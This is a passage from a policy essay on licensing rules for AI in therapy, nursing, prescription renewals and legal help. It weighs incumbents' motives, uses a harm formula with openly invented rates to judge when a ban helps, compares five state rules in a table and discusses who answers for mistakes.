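The first two questions deserve the most weight because they concern what the rule does. The third and fifth help show whether the rule's supporters are worried about bad work or about competition. A state that would still exclude an AI that outperforms licence holders needs some reason other than the quality of the AI's work.

The more a rule restricts, the more evidence should be needed to justify it. The EU directive scales its assessments this way, and the same approach makes sense for AI. Requiring a label on a chat window needs much less evidence than banning the chatbot.

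### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) described the coalition behind laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the laws shut down their legal competition. Yandle, then executive director of the FTC, used the pair to explain why costly rules are so hard to remove.

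He didn't argue that such rules are harmless. But neither the bootleggers' profits nor a profession's income shows whether the activity being restricted does harm. Doctors campaigned for midwife licensing partly because they wanted fewer midwives, but the laws still saved mothers' lives. Occupational associations started at least 83 percent of the sunrise reviews that Sanchez and colleagues collected, and consumer advocates started only 4 percent. Rejecting every rule that a profession supports would mean rejecting nearly all proposals, including the good ones.

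Incumbents' support for a rule is a reason to check the evidence more carefully and to look for parts that help only them. For example, Georgia required a dentist to be in the building while a customer had her teeth scanned, which made work for dentists but added little safety. People who want a rule removed should face the same suspicion. Edwards asked the senator to consider the incentives of physicians who opposed the midwife bill, and AI companies have incentives just as strong to get rules removed.

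Yandle also thought that regulators have their own interest in simple, uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and require fewer decisions that could turn out to be mistakes. This may be part of why a flat ban on AI therapy appeals to them. An agency might have to answer for a user's death if it approved an app, but few people would blame it if a ban left someone without help.

New technology can also lead a protected group to oppose the rules that protect it, according to Yandle. Psychologists show signs of this. The head of their Maine association opposed the state's therapy bill because it limited her members' own use of AI.

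### When a ban reduces harm

Let hA be the chance that someone comes to harm when using the AI, hP the chance with a professional, and h0 the chance with no help. Let s be the share of the AI's users who would see a professional if the state banned the AI, and suppose the rest would get no help. The average chance of harm under the ban is then

s × hP + (1 − s) × h0

The ban reduces harm if this is lower than hA. As long as no help is riskier than a professional, the condition becomes

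s > (h0 − hA) / (h0 − hP)

The fraction is the amount of risk the AI removes for someone with no other help, divided by the amount a professional would remove.

Suppose the AI harms 3 percent of its users, a professional would harm 1 percent, and 6 percent would come to harm with no help. These rates are invented. The fraction is 3/5, so the ban reduces harm only if more than 60 percent of users would otherwise see a professional. For 1,000 users, the numbers look like this:

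| Users who would see a professional | Harmed with the AI | Harmed under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 50 |
| 60% | 30 | 30 |
| 80% | 30 | 20 |

If a milder rule, such as compulsory testing, cut the AI's rate from 3 to 2 percent, a ban would then reduce harm only if more than 80 percent of users had a professional to go to. A legislature should therefore compare a ban with a reasonably regulated AI, rather than with the worst product on sale.

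Sometimes s doesn't matter. If the AI is more dangerous than no help (hA above h0), a ban reduces harm whatever its users do next. A chatbot that talks people out of going to hospital could be an example. If the AI is safer than a professional (hA below hP), a ban increases harm even if every user can see a professional instead. And if professionals are no safer than no help, a ban can reduce harm only when the AI is more dangerous than no help.

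The formula leaves out several things that a legislature would care about:

- **Price.** A user who switches to a professional may be a little safer but much poorer.
- **Severity.** The formula counts a missed week of tablets and a death as one harm each, unless someone weights them.
- **Other people.** The formula counts harm to users but not to anyone else, such as their opponents in court.
- **Errors that occur together.** A 3 percent rate from scattered mistakes is easier for hospitals to cope with than one faulty update that injures 3 percent of users in a week.

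It also assumes that people who lose the AI get either a professional or nothing. Many would switch to a different chatbot, in which case h0 should be the risk with that chatbot. Researchers have to measure hA with ordinary people using the product, because the same models did far worse when ordinary people used them than when tested alone.

### Five rules compared

The table applies the first five questions to rules from earlier sections and adds each rule's main supporters.

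| Rule | Harm measured? | Milder option | Same standard for people? | May licence holders use the AI? | Can performance earn permission? | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false claims of a licence | False claims recorded, resulting harm not measured | Disclaimers, probably too weak | Yes | Yes | Not needed | State officials, doctors, health workers |
| No nursing titles for AI (Oregon) | No | A notice that the caller is AI | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Nurses |
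| No AI therapy (Illinois) | Only in limited tests | Title rule, testing, monitoring | No, pastors and peer groups are exempt | Within strict limits | No | Social workers, consumer groups |
| Physician approves each renewal | Partly, in Utah | Lab tests for risky drugs, random checks | On paper | Yes | Only in pilots | Physicians, Public Citizen |
| UPL law against tailored legal help | Very little | Testing, insurance, error reports | Yes | Yes, if a lawyer checks the output | Not in most states | Lawyers |

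The ban on false licence claims does best, even though nobody has measured how many users believe the claims or act on them. It removes no advice, so almost nothing counts against it in the formula. Companies can also comply cheaply. The law firm Troutman (2026) tells clients not to imply that their AI performs services that require a licence. A good version of the ban would still leave room for fiction. Under the federal CHATBOT Act, the test would be what the output implies to a reasonable user, according to Congress Docket's *To prohibit the marketing, advertising, or provision of professional services*.

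Oregon's nurse title law is similar but probably has less effect, since the software can make the same call under the name "AI care assistant". A simple experiment could show whether patients follow bad advice more readily when they think it comes from a nurse, but that evidence is missing. Washington's law is harder to judge because it also reserves nursing services for humans. Without the software, a patient recovering from surgery might get a follow-up call from a nurse or no call at all. The hospital usually makes that choice, so a regulator would have to ask hospitals what they would do.

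Illinois's therapy ban fares worst on these questions. It mostly doesn't cover the general chatbots in the families' lawsuits. Under the EU directive, exceptions to a rule should fit its purpose, and the ban's exemption for pastors with no clinical training is hard to reconcile with a rule about unqualified care. The state's regulator also said the law would protect the jobs of behavioural health providers. The directive accepts the protection of workers as a public interest, but protecting these jobs looks more like an economic reason.

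Some points favour the state. Illinois restricts its own therapists' use of AI almost as tightly as it restricts companies, which suggests the rule isn't meant only to enrich therapists. A state can also decide that mental illness is risky enough to justify more than a title rule. The Therabot trial suggests that hA can be lower than h0 for a closely monitored product, but no trial has compared such a product with a therapist, and nobody has measured s. If most of Ash's Illinois users switched to ChatGPT, the ban helped them only if ChatGPT is safer than Ash.

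A sign-off rule needs a different calculation, because patients can still get the service, though at a higher price or after a delay. Using the same invented rates, suppose a physician's approval cuts the AI's rate of harm from 3 to 2 percent, but some patients then go without their drug and face a 6 percent risk. The rule reduces harm only if fewer than a quarter of patients go without. If approval cuts the rate only to 2.9 percent, the limit is about 3 percent of patients.

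The right rule for renewals may therefore differ from drug to drug. Utah has measured how often physicians disagree with the AI, but it still needs to find out how often requiring their approval prevents an injury and how many patients go without drugs while waiting for that approval. Until it knows, requiring physicians to approve every renewal is easier to defend as a stage in a trial than as a permanent rule.

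In the Massachusetts eviction trial, about a third of tenants offered a lawyer lost their homes, compared with two-thirds of those who had only limited help. The Legal Services Corporation's survey implies that low-income Americans get enough legal help for about 8 percent of their serious civil problems. As a rough calculation, if 8 percent of a chatbot's users would otherwise have a lawyer and the rest would have limited help, banning it under UPL rules would save homes only if more than 64 percent of its users lost theirs. The chatbot would therefore have to be only slightly better than limited help to justify allowing it.

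That standard is low, but nobody has tested whether a chatbot meets it. The trial covered one court, the survey covered every kind of civil problem, and people who use chatbots may be better able to afford lawyers than the people in the survey. The calculation also leaves out landlords' interests, and some of the tenants who lost their homes had no good defence.

Legal advice also differs from therapy in that bad filings cost opponents and courts money. This helps the bar's case, because the EU directive's preference for milder rules applies only where the customer alone is at risk. But a rule aimed at the filings would address that harm more directly. A court can require litigants to check their citations and can restrict those who repeatedly file without grounds, and neither step blocks good advice.

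### Who answers for a mistake

As well as accuracy, a licence provides a person whom a patient can question and a board can discipline. Suppose a family court asks a psychologist which parent a child should live with. The losing parent's lawyer can cross-examine the psychologist about what she saw, what she ignored and why. A program might make the right recommendation more often and give reasons for it, but those reasons might not describe how it reached the recommendation. A parent could fairly object to losing a child that way, whatever the program's error rate. The formula leaves out this objection because it includes only outcomes.

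The argument supports a reserved act only to the extent that licence holders answer for their work. The physician named on Doctronic's renewals adds little accountability, since Utah won't discipline her for relying on the AI. A physician who approves sixty AI decisions an hour can lose her licence, but she probably couldn't explain any one of them. Boards can also be lenient, as Allensworth found in Tennessee.

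A company can provide some of the same accountability if the law requires it. England's regulator holds named solicitors responsible for Garfield AI's work. A company can also store every conversation, which would give an investigator a fuller record than most clinicians' notes. But Doctronic's original terms set a low cap on the damages patients could recover, so a state can't leave accountability to the company.

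How much a human adds depends on the decision. When software wrongly renews a blood pressure drug, the patient mainly needs someone to correct the mistake, pay for the damage and prevent a repeat, and a company can do that. When a court takes away someone's child, or a hospital confines a patient against his will, the parent or patient has a strong claim to reasons from a person who can defend them. A person may need to make those decisions even if the software is more accurate.

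Companies can also disappear, as SmileDirectClub did, so a state that makes a company responsible needs insurance and records that will outlast it.
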